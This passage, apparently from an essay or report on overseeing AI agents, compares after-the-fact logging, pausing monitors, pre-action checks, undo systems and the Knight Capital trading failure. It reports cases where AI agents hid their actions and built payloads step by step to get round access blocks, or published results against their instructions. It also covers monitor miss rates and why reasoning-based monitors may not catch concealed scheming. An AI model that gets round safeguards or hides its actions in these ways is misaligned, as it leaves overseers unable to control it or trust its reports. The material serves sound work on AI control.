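Keeping enough records for this is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients, and consider it impractical for the bank to keep a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They recommend more detailed monitoring where the stakes are higher. This seems sensible, but a company that follows this advice will have the least detailed records where it expected the fewest problems, and some unforeseen failures will happen there.

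### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

The most detailed working example comes from OpenAI, which in March 2026 described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. These agents can reach some internal systems, read the code of their safeguards and in some cases try to change it. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) gives the company's figures.

The monitor begins after a session ends. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the whole conversation, including the tool calls, their results and the agent's chain of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer). It checks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigns a category and a severity to anything suspicious and sends the case to human reviewers. An action at the start of a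 two-hour session could therefore go undetected for two and a half hours.

Over about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. Roughly 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because of red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour to test the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and others they had not reported.

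Tarre describes a case in which an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways round the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps, so that no single step looked obviously wrong, before using a method that the rules allowed. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to wording in its own developer prompt that had encouraged it. After the company changed the wording, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

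An access rule blocked the agent's first attempt, and the review of the whole session showed what the agent did next. If OpenAI had relied on the block alone, it might have counted the case as a success and left the prompt unchanged. Nian and colleagues argue more generally, in response to the view that blocking matters more than auditing, that a blocked action still needs an explanation.

### How much the monitor missed

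OpenAI's published figures cannot show how many problems the monitor missed. Suppose that the tens of millions were 20 million trajectories, that each was one conversation, and that all 1,000 alerts were genuine. The monitor would have missed a third of the misbehaviour of this kind if 1,500 trajectories contained it, and 95% if 20,000 did, which is one in a thousand. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet measure the miss rate with confidence on real, open-ended work.

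The agreement with employees' reports is better evidence, but its strength depends on the number of reports, which Tarre does not give. If there were thirty, and they were a random sample of all the problems, a monitor that missed one problem in ten would have caught all thirty only about 4% of the time, so the true miss rate would probably be lower than one in ten. But employees report the problems they notice, which are not a random sample. Whatever makes an incident obvious to a person probably also makes it easier for the monitor to detect, so both could miss a subtle incident.

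Red-teaming could settle part of the question, because the people who stage an incident know that it happened. But the published figures cover only alerts, not the staged incidents that the monitor missed. They also do not separate staged cases from real ones, so nobody can calculate the monitor's precision from them. In a separate test, where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, the latest monitor made no mistakes, but OpenAI says that the test is easier than real use in several respects.

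Coverage of more than 99.9% could also leave out nearly 20,000 of 20 million trajectories, about twenty times the number of moderate alerts. Most of the uncovered work takes place in custom or local setups, which may differ from ordinary use in important ways.

The absence of top-severity alerts calls for particular caution because the monitor relies partly on the agent's chain of thought, where a model that was scheming competently might leave little evidence. By March 2026, OpenAI had found no sign of motives beyond the user's task. This is reassuring about clumsy or openly stated plans, but much less so about concealed ones.

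The example shows only that a company can review very large numbers of agents' sessions, find incidents that its staff would probably have missed, and use them to change the system. It does not show that this made the company safe, and OpenAI does not claim that it did. OpenAI presents the monitor as one control among several and says that it would be more valuable if it reviewed sessions faster, possibly fast enough to check actions before they happen.

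### The next victim

A critic can accept all of this and reply that a better rule in February can prevent only later leaks and does nothing for the customers whose payment histories have already leaked.

Deterrence is a partial exception, because the threat of a penalty takes effect before the act. If the prospect of a fine leads the company to test its mailing in January, the log has protected those customers even if nobody reads it. But deterrence works only on people who can be penalized.

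As the objection says, learning from records does not protect the first victim of a failure, but many pre-action checks have the same limitation. A company is most likely to have a rule against attachments containing several customers' data if it has already sent one. If the rules do not cover a failure and the approver does not foresee it, the first victim is harmed under either system, unless a policy of refusing by default happens to block the action.

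The importance of protecting later victims depends on how many there would be. If the same fault recurred every month, the company would send 336 faulty emails in a year. If it used a log to find and repair the fault after the first mailing, it would send only 28. This assumes there is time between failures to read the log and make the repair. If a vendor supplied the same agent to 200 companies, and all of them sent their reminders on the first of the month, 5,600 customers would receive the wrong file before anyone learned of the fault. Lampson made a similar observation about attackers on the internet, who could damage millions of systems at once.

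The repair may also be incomplete, as OpenAI's new prompt was, and some first failures are too serious to be treated as lessons. Lampson recommends accepting a risk when protection would cost more than the expected loss, which he calculates as the cost of recovery multiplied by the probability of needing it. This works for a forged credit card, where the bank can put a price on recovery, but not for a leaked payment history, which has no recovery cost to use in the calculation because the company cannot get it back.

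## The view that a monitor should be able to pause a running agent

Nobody can retrieve the leaked payment histories, but a monitor that could pause the agent could have stopped the mailing after the first few faulty emails. Some AI developers and researchers favour such monitors, which let most actions go ahead without approval. The idea appeals to people who think that checks on single actions miss too much and interrupt too often, and that reading a log afterwards is too late.

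### Harmless steps that add up to harm

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes almost the same failure as the subscription company's. A user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads customers' emails, saves what it finds to a working file and emails the team through an outside service. The email contains raw customer data as well as the summary. A check that judged each step separately would probably approve all of them, because the task calls for each one.

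An attacker can produce the same pattern on purpose. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes how someone can split a harmful aim into requests and actions that each look plausible, so the aim is apparent only over the whole run. It concludes that a control should weigh the evidence from all the earlier steps before the agent takes the next one.

Fixed rules like Schneider's can catch only the sequences that somebody thought of in advance. A language model can consider more broadly where the run is heading and whether the user would approve of the result. In the mailing, it could compare the attached file with the employee's request for one invoice per customer.

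### Predicting where a run is heading

Dhodapkar and Pishori tried to stop such runs before the harm occurred. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The violated level is permanent because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

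The researchers used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from one level to another. At the mild level, an agent has a 13% chance of committing a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at that level and a 13% chance of moving to the elevated level. At the elevated level, the chance of a violation is 7% per step. The probability of a violation within two steps of the mild level is therefore 0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07), or about 24%. Within five steps, it averages 46%, but it is 85% for communication tasks and below 5% at every level for system administration and debugging. The monitor intervenes when the figure for the relevant type of task passes a threshold.

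In a test on 72 runs, this monitor flagged 36 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation, an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. It also flagged four of the 34 runs that did not end in one. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 of the violations and raised 13 false alarms. When it also received the three most recent steps, it caught two more violations but raised three more false alarms.

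The type of task may explain most of this apparently strong support for watching trajectories. In the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with six of the other 157. A program that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the start, without watching any steps, would have caught 97% of the violations and flagged 12% of the harmless runs. The monitor caught 95% of the violations and also flagged 12% of the harmless runs.

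The definition of a violation is also crude. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their system tracks which tool the agent used but not what the email contained, so an email can count as a violation even if the agent removed everything sensitive from it. Under that definition, the subscription agent's twelve correct emails would also be violations.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI has used a pausing monitor on real work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods, which the company first used internally, on a limited basis and under observation. Earlier models had generally stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round. In one case, it published results outside the company although its instructions limited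 them to an internal channel. In another, after a security check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing and carried on. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions, and gave users a clearer view of what the agent was doing. It also built a monitor that checks the trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can resume it if the alarm was false.

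OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The replay is weak evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI describes the set of cases as small and gives no detection rate. The company could not rebuild each environment perfectly, and the model does not behave identically every time, so a run might raise no alarm because the model never attempted the original action. OpenAI also graded its own results. One miss it classed as low-severity was an attempt to connect to other employees' computing resources without good reason, which an outside assessor might have graded differently. The quiet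 weeks after access resumed are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had retrained the model as well as monitoring it.

The account is more persuasive about the value of being able to stop. The failures appeared in use rather than in tests, and the company could limit them because few people had access and it could withdraw that access. But people made that decision, and it applied to the whole model. The monitor that pauses single sessions came later.

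### Rules that choose what a model examines

A language model could read the whole trajectory before every action, but this would be expensive. Some designs therefore use cheap fixed rules to choose the few actions that a model examines. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, describe one that works as follows:

1. Software records the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data it exchanges, in a log that the agent cannot alter.
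2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules compare it with known patterns. A pattern may be a single command or a sequence, such as access to sensitive data followed by an outgoing transfer.
3. If no rule matches, the action runs. If one does, the software holds the action while a language model reads the task and the recent record and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious.
4. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the software blocks the pending action and terminates the agent.

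A language model also writes the rules. It studies the system's mistakes on practice runs and proposes changes to the rules and to the auditing model's instructions. The system keeps a change only if it raises a score:

J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀

TPR is the share of harmful runs that the system flags, FPR is the false alarm rate, and C/C₀ is the audit cost relative to the starting version's. With this weighting, halving the original cost counts as much as catching five more of every hundred harmful runs.

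The researchers then replayed 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them harmful, and compared the tuned system with its starting version and with a model that audits every action.

| Design | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules select actions, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
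| Rules select actions, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and providers usually charge by the token. The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing and raised half as many false alarms, but it missed seven more harmful runs. The untuned version examined almost three times as many actions as the tuned one but caught half as many harmful runs, which suggests that the auditing model's instructions matter at least as much as the number of actions it reads.

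In 14 of the 59 harmful runs that the tuned system flagged, the auditing model's provider refused the request, apparently because the record contained harmful content, and the researchers counted the refusal as an alarm. Without these refusals, the system would have caught at least 56% of harmful runs. A company could reasonably stop an agent after such a refusal, but it would be relying on another company's filter, which might change. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since it reached 24% on a separate validation set.

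Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from a similar combination in *StepShield*. They tested monitors on 216 simulated coding runs, half of them harmful. A language model that examined every step flagged 95% of the harmful runs and 6% of the harmless ones. When 847 fixed patterns were applied first and the model saw only the uncertain steps, the combination flagged 76% of the harmful runs and 44% of the harmless ones. This is probably because the patterns could settle a case either way without the model, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' system a matching rule only sends the action to the model. Fixed rules seem to be more useful for choosing what to examine than for deciding whether it is harmful.

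In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A model gives most other actions a quick yes or no before they run, and reasons at length only about those it would block. The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The quick check alone would have missed 6.6% of those actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. A blocked agent can try a safer route, and repeated blocks stop the run.

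The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations because a persuasive one might sway the verdict, and the results because attackers can plant instructions in them. In the subscription company's case, such a reviewer could see that every email after the twelfth included the search file, but not what the file contained. OpenAI's monitors do read the agent's reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual motives.

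A model that misses 17% of overreaching actions may still do better than a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed permission requests, one of which researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, which others had inferred from the number of requests. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic ran the study on its own product.

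### Pauses that come after the harm

People who want a check before each action can object that a pause often comes after the harmful step. How much this matters depends on when the damage happens. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a monitor credit for blocking a run at any point between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the overall goal. This makes sense for an attack that takes several preparatory steps before it does damage. In the mailing, every faulty email did damage, but a monitor that stopped the run at the twenty-seventh email would still earn credit.

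Felicia and colleagues use a stricter measure, counting a detection as early only if it comes at the first harmful step or within the next three. By this measure, 89% of the language model's detections were early, typically at the harmful step itself. For data theft the figure fell to 78%, based on only about eighteen runs. Even an early detection can be too late for some people. If the monitor first flagged a problem three emails after the first faulty one, three customers would already have the file. If the harmful step deletes a database, a pause three steps later would come too late to prevent the deletion.

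Pausing an agent also requires a gap between its steps. If the subscription agent had sent all forty emails with one script, a monitor that read only completed actions would have been too late to stop any of them.

Some monitoring systems leave the decision to pause to people, which adds to the delay. OpenAI extended its monitoring of training and testing after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour.

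Supporters can reply that a monitor need not wait for an action to finish. Zhang and colleagues' system holds the selected action until the model has read the record, and Anthropic's works in a similar way. But such a monitor is a pre-action check that also uses the record, so the two views differ mainly over who sets the limits. A language model does not meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify the monitor. Supporters accept this because they think no one can write down every harmful sequence of actions in advance.

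### The cost of continuous review

Monitoring an agent throughout a run can take far more computation than reviewing the record once at the end. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) explains that a guard model that writes out its verdicts has to reread the whole record so far for each up-to-date judgement. The coding sessions that *Aegis OS* analysed averaged 540 tool calls. Checking a session of that length after every call means reading one step, then two, and so on up to 540, for a total of 146,070 steps, compared with 540 for a single review at the end.

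Developers can reduce this by storing part of the model's earlier work and reusing it, which makes repeated text cheaper to process. Zhang and colleagues also give their auditing model only the original task and a fixed number of recent records. This limits the cost of each audit in a long session, but if the agent ran the customer search several hundred steps before it attached the file, the model might not receive the record of that search.

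OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between types of work. At that rate, a company that spent $100,000 a month on running agents would pay another $20,000 to monitor them. The system already reserves its most compute-intensive analysis for suspicious cases. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not charge customers for the monitoring and has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the overall bill.

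Some checks add much less overhead. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations in a model's output, whose overhead fell from 23% to about 1% after the company began running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on the small share that looked risky. Trajectory monitoring would probably add more than 1%, because it has to follow an agent through hundreds of actions and these classifiers do not.

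These figures exclude the people who decide what to do with a paused agent. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, and that analysts there already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Reviewing a pause can also require knowledge that security analysts do not have. If a monitor pauses a bank's agent during a check on a new client, the reviewer may have to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory while the client waits.

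## Whether a response can arrive in time and undo the harm

Unless someone can pause an agent, it keeps working while a reviewer decides what to do. The value of an alert then depends on how much damage the agent does before somebody acts and how much of that damage people can reverse.

### Schwartau's timing condition

In *Time-based security explained*, the security writer Winn Schwartau (1998) proposed formulas that measure security in units of time. The main one is P > D + R, where P is how long a protective device holds off an attacker, D is how long it takes to detect the attack, and R is how long it takes to respond. If the condition holds, the defenders arrive before the attacker gets through.

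Schwartau illustrates it with a jewellery shop. The alarm goes off a second after the robbers break the window. The police need 20 seconds to analyse the call, 20 seconds to contact a car, and one to four minutes to drive to the shop, so the robbers assume they have about two minutes. If the glass gives no protection, P is zero and the robbers have D + R, or 121 seconds, to take what they can. If the glass could withstand five minutes of hammering, the police would arrive while the robbers were still outside.

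Schwartau measures the maximum risk to a network by its exposure time, which is the time an intruder has to do damage. He thought nobody could measure how well protection works, so organisations should rely on it less and speed up detection and reaction. This argument for alerts assumes that an intruder needs time to do damage, as robbers do to carry jewellery out, but an agent may not need that time.

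### Harm in one step and harm that accumulates

For an agent, D is the detection delay and R is the response delay. P is the time between the agent's action and the harm. When an agent transfers money or emails a file, P is close to zero, so no alert raised after the action can satisfy the condition, however fast it is. When the harm builds up, as in a leak that continues for hours, a late response still fails to prevent it but can limit it. A simple formula covers both cases:

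L = a + r × min(D + R, T)

L is the total loss, a is the immediate loss, r is the rate of further loss, and T is the time after which the harm would end by itself.

Suppose an agent works for two hours and does something harmful at minute 10. A program reviews the session 30 minutes after it ends, as OpenAI's monitor can, and a person then needs 20 minutes to examine the alert and act. The alert comes at minute 150, so D is 140 minutes. The response comes at minute 170, so R is 20 minutes and the total delay is 160 minutes.

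If an agent transfers $20,000 to the wrong account, the loss is $20,000 whether someone responds after 160 minutes or 160 seconds. If the agent instead sets up a forwarding rule that copies 50 customer records a minute to an outside address, 8,000 records leak in the 160 minutes before anyone removes the rule. The table compares this arrangement with faster ones.

| Arrangement | Delay | Lost in the transfer | Records leaked |
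|---|---|---|---|
| Review after the session, then 20 minutes of triage | 160 minutes | $20,000 | 8,000 |
| Alert within 5 minutes, then 20 minutes of triage | 25 minutes | $20,000 | 1,250 |
| Monitor stops the activity within 1 minute | 1 minute | $20,000 | 50 |
| Pre-action check that recognises the problem | None | $0 | 0 |

The leak figures assume that the forwarding rule stays active after the session ends. If the agent had sent the records itself, the leak would have ended with the session at minute 120, after 110 minutes and 5,500 records. The response at minute 170 would then have prevented nothing, although the company would still learn whom to notify.

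A review at the end of a session also comes later when the session is longer. If the agent worked for ten hours instead of two, the same action at minute 10 would go uncorrected for 640 minutes, and 32,000 records would leak. Without any review, the delay could be even longer. Kostis Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that people may need hours or days to notice an agent's mistake. This leak would expose 72,000 records in one day.

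Some harm takes several steps to prepare, which gives defenders a little time. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor flagged violations an average of 3.7 steps before they happened. At the subscription agent's pace of one action every ten seconds, that is 37 seconds. Software could stop the agent in that time, but a person who first had to read the alert probably could not.

A company can also create protection time by delaying the action. Suppose the subscription company's software held every email in an outbox for 15 minutes before sending it. In the slow case described earlier, the alert came four minutes after the first faulty email, and the analyst needed another minute to read it. The analyst would then have ten minutes to delete all twenty-eight faulty emails before any were sent. *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, a blog post by miclchen, recommends this general approach,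 in which an agent's actions have no outside effect until someone has reviewed them.

The outbox is a form of real-time enforcement, but unlike most approval systems, it sends each email unless someone objects, so employees don't have to approve forty reminders. A reminder is just as useful 15 minutes late, but the same delay on every command would do much more harm if an agent were repairing a failing system.

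### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A well-documented example of a response that came too late involves ordinary trading software. On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker whose trading made up about 10% of the volume in listed US shares, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described what happened in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

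Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the days before the failure, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that setting activated it on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function, so it no longer stopped.

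From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 automated emails to a group of staff, naming SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes to find the fault before it could do this damage. But nobody had designed the emails as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and Knight did not act on this real-time record of the problem.

After the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in another 74. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the router kept running. That average is only a rough guide to what a faster response would have saved, because the loss also depended on how prices moved.

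Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, so the detection delay was short and most of the 45 minutes was response delay. Knight's main monitoring tool displayed positions after the trades had happened, and it could not stop new orders or raise an alert. It did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate figures. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account that held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

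That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. At the failure's average rate, the router would have exceeded the limit in about a second. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since it already had one for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

The staff then suspected the new code and made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they too began to send unwanted orders. In the formula for loss, a response brings r down to zero, but this one raised it. Staff could have stopped the orders without knowing the cause by disconnecting the router, and the SEC found that they had needed clear guidance on when to do that. People who must diagnose a fault before they are allowed to stop a system will usually take longer to stop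 it, and they may act on the wrong diagnosis.

The case also suggests that companies do not reliably learn from their records. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate prices. It fixed that desk's system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC found that Knight had generally responded to incidents this narrowly.

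### A rule that requires checks before orders

By the time of the failure, US law already required brokers to check orders in advance. The SEC adopted rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to begin complying in July 2011. According to SEC staff guidance, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed set limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The software can check each order alone or several orders over a short period, so the rule covers harmful sequences as well as single bad orders. A broker must also have controls designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset financial limit.

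The final text of *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) also requires that surveillance staff receive reports of trades immediately after they happen. The SEC did not accept these reports as a substitute for a check before the trade.

Knight's customer interface and order management system both screened orders before they reached its router, SMARS, but the fault was in the router, so these checks missed it. Comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it would have revealed the problem, but Knight had no such control. For an AI agent, screening the user's request is like Knight's early checks, and checking the tool call is closer to what the SEC wanted.

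The rule alone did not protect Knight. The chief executive had signed a defective certificate in March 2012, believing that the company complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule. That was less than 3% of what the failure had cost, so the prospect of such a fine can have given Knight little extra reason to be careful.

### Judging an action after it has happened

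A slow response would matter much less if people could always reverse an agent's mistakes. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) based *GoEX*, an early design for running agents, on this ability to reverse actions. They argued that people find it hard to judge code before it runs and much easier to judge its result, so their software lets the agent act, shows the user what happened and offers to undo it.

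To undo a request to an outside service, the software looks in a table for the opposite action, such as deleting a Slack message the agent just posted. If the table has no entry, a language model writes one, and the software records whether it worked. The researchers accept that this gives no guarantee and allows the model to be wrong once about each new action. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions it lists.

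GoEX can handle a database change in two ways. It can leave the change provisional until the user accepts it, which guarantees that the user can cancel it but may make other users wait. Or it can make the change at once and rely on a model to write the reversal, which GoEX first tests on a small imitation of the database.

When an action can't be reversed, GoEX falls back on damage confinement, which means limiting in advance what the agent can reach. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account. The software gives the agent credentials only for services the user mentions in the request, and the user can let the agent read email without letting it send any.

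Patil and colleagues introduce their design with an example that damage confinement does not solve. A user asks an assistant to email their boss, and the assistant sends a sensitive message to the wrong person. Nobody can reliably recall the email, and an assistant limited to reading email could not have done the task. The subscription company has the same problem.

### Restoring an earlier state

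Later systems can restore more than GoEX could. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, combine a snapshot of the agent's own files and running programs with a way of reversing changes in outside services that have no undo function. Their prototype does this for a database as follows:

1. The agent asks to change or delete some rows, and a program between the agent and the database receives the request.
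2. The program saves the old contents of the rows and makes the change in a single transaction, so that neither can happen without the other. It also notes which rows the change affected.
3. It adds the reversing action to an undo log.
4. If the user or the agent asks for a rollback, the software applies the reversing actions in reverse order and then restores the files and programs from the snapshot.

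In tests on system and database administration, this made tasks take 1% to 3% longer. The guarantee assumes that nobody else is changing the agent's part of the database. The program also refuses to run any request that it cannot reverse. Povey's 1999 design had the same restriction.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent itself decide when to return to an earlier point in its work. The software saves the agent's files and the text it has been working from at every step, so an agent that gets stuck can go back with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time without this ability and 87.8% with it. When the agent retried 50 runs that had already failed, it completed 8% by carrying on from the point of failure and 30% by going back.

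In one task, an agent using a smaller model ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files that it was supposed to preserve. When the agent could not undo this, it made new damaged files that did not match the originals, and the run failed. The agent finished the task when it could undo the mistake, recovering the original files and keeping its earlier repairs.

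Restoring the files was essential. When the researchers reset only the agent's working text and not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding. An agent seems to do worse when its record no longer matches its environment than when it carries on from its mistakes.

These results measure whether agents finish tasks, so they are weaker evidence about undoing harm that nobody has noticed. After each attempt, the test software reported the first requirement the agent had failed. The subscription agent would have had no such message to warn it that it was attaching the wrong file. Zhuang and colleagues also state that their system cannot undo network requests or anything else outside the agent's workspace.

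Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause new harm. If an agent sends an email and is then restored to a point before it did so, it may send the email again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several studies showing that restored agents can repeat external actions unless the system has recorded which ones already took effect. Safe recovery therefore depends on the log, which is a use separate from deterrence and investigation.

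An undo that waits for a person is still slow. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a repair system that avoids the wait by grouping changes into short transactions and keeping a list of the actions taken. If a measure of the problem's severity shows that a transaction made it worse, the software reverses the transaction. This would suit the agent repairing a failing system, where the result of a change is quickly visible. It would not help with harm that does not show up in any measurement.

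Most agent systems have no undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep information between sessions, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Some of those reverse only the agent's memory, and fewer still can reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

### What people cannot restore

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring exactly what existed before an action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the agent's action must be able to write that state back without another person's help. Nobody outside must have seen, received or acted on the change. The paper points out that an audit log may meet only the first requirement. Many logs would not meet even that one, since an entry recording that a file was deleted does not contain the file.

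They use these requirements to sort actions into five classes. The examples here come from the subscription company:

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing to recover | Act freely | Searching customer records |
| Restorable | Exact restoration | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Overcharging a customer who will accept a refund |
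| Hard to recover | Help from a person, or effort without a clear limit | Ask each time | Removing a colleague's access |
| Irreversible | No recovery | Never act alone | Sending out payment histories |

Knight's trades show why the cost of a compensating action has to be known in advance. Each trade could be followed by its opposite, since a broker can sell what it has bought. But nobody could say beforehand how much selling would cost, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

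Disclosure fails the third requirement, so no improvement in backups would have helped the subscription company's customers.

Even reversible changes become harder to reverse with time. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it later, and then restored the whole file from a saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this erased the other person's edit. Software that merged the changes could remove only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but it left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added afterwards. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

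The 160-minute delay therefore matters for reversible harm too. If an agent scrambles a customer list at minute 10 and colleagues work from it until minute 170, restoring the old list discards nearly three hours of their work. Patil and colleagues similarly noted that late feedback gives others time to build on a mistake.

Many of the tools that agents use have irreversible effects. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and labelled 115 of the 203 that change anything, or 57%, as irreversible. They drafted these labels with help from an AI system. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools, also with AI help, his ratings matched the draft in only half the cases. He rated most of the others as harder to reverse, so the draft may be too optimistic.

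A policy based on these classes would still interrupt people. In a replay of 1,209 harmless recorded runs, software that asked for approval of every action outside the first two classes would have made 1,904 requests, about 1.6 per run. Backing up files first would have removed only one of those requests, because few of the recorded actions changed private files. Backups reduce the need for approval only if the agent's work consists largely of changes that a backup can undo.

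### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

A company can largely work out before an agent starts whether its actions can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that how far a task can be rolled back depends on the agent's tools, and so is known in advance. The non-profit Partnership on AI proposed a broader test in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025). Under this test, the need for real-time detection depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, whether people can reverse them, and the agent's affordances, which include its autonomy, memory and the flexibility of its tools.

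An agent that reorganises files inside a closed workspace, with snapshots, scores low on all three. A log and a daily review may be enough, as long as the review happens before colleagues have done much work on the files. The subscription agent also has an ordinary office task, but it can disclose payment histories, and nobody can reverse a disclosure. It needs a check or a delay before it sends each email.

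If the company then let that agent run code, the stakes and reversibility of each email would stay the same, but the agent's affordances would grow because one script could send the whole mailing. The company would have to check the script or hold the emails in the outbox.

Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. This is a reason to spend less on monitoring agents whose mistakes people can easily reverse. But a company that rated each action separately could still underestimate the risk. A single mistaken share purchase would have been cheap and easy for Knight to offset, but its router could make millions of them before anyone decided to disconnect it.

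## Whether the record is complete, tamper-proof and readable

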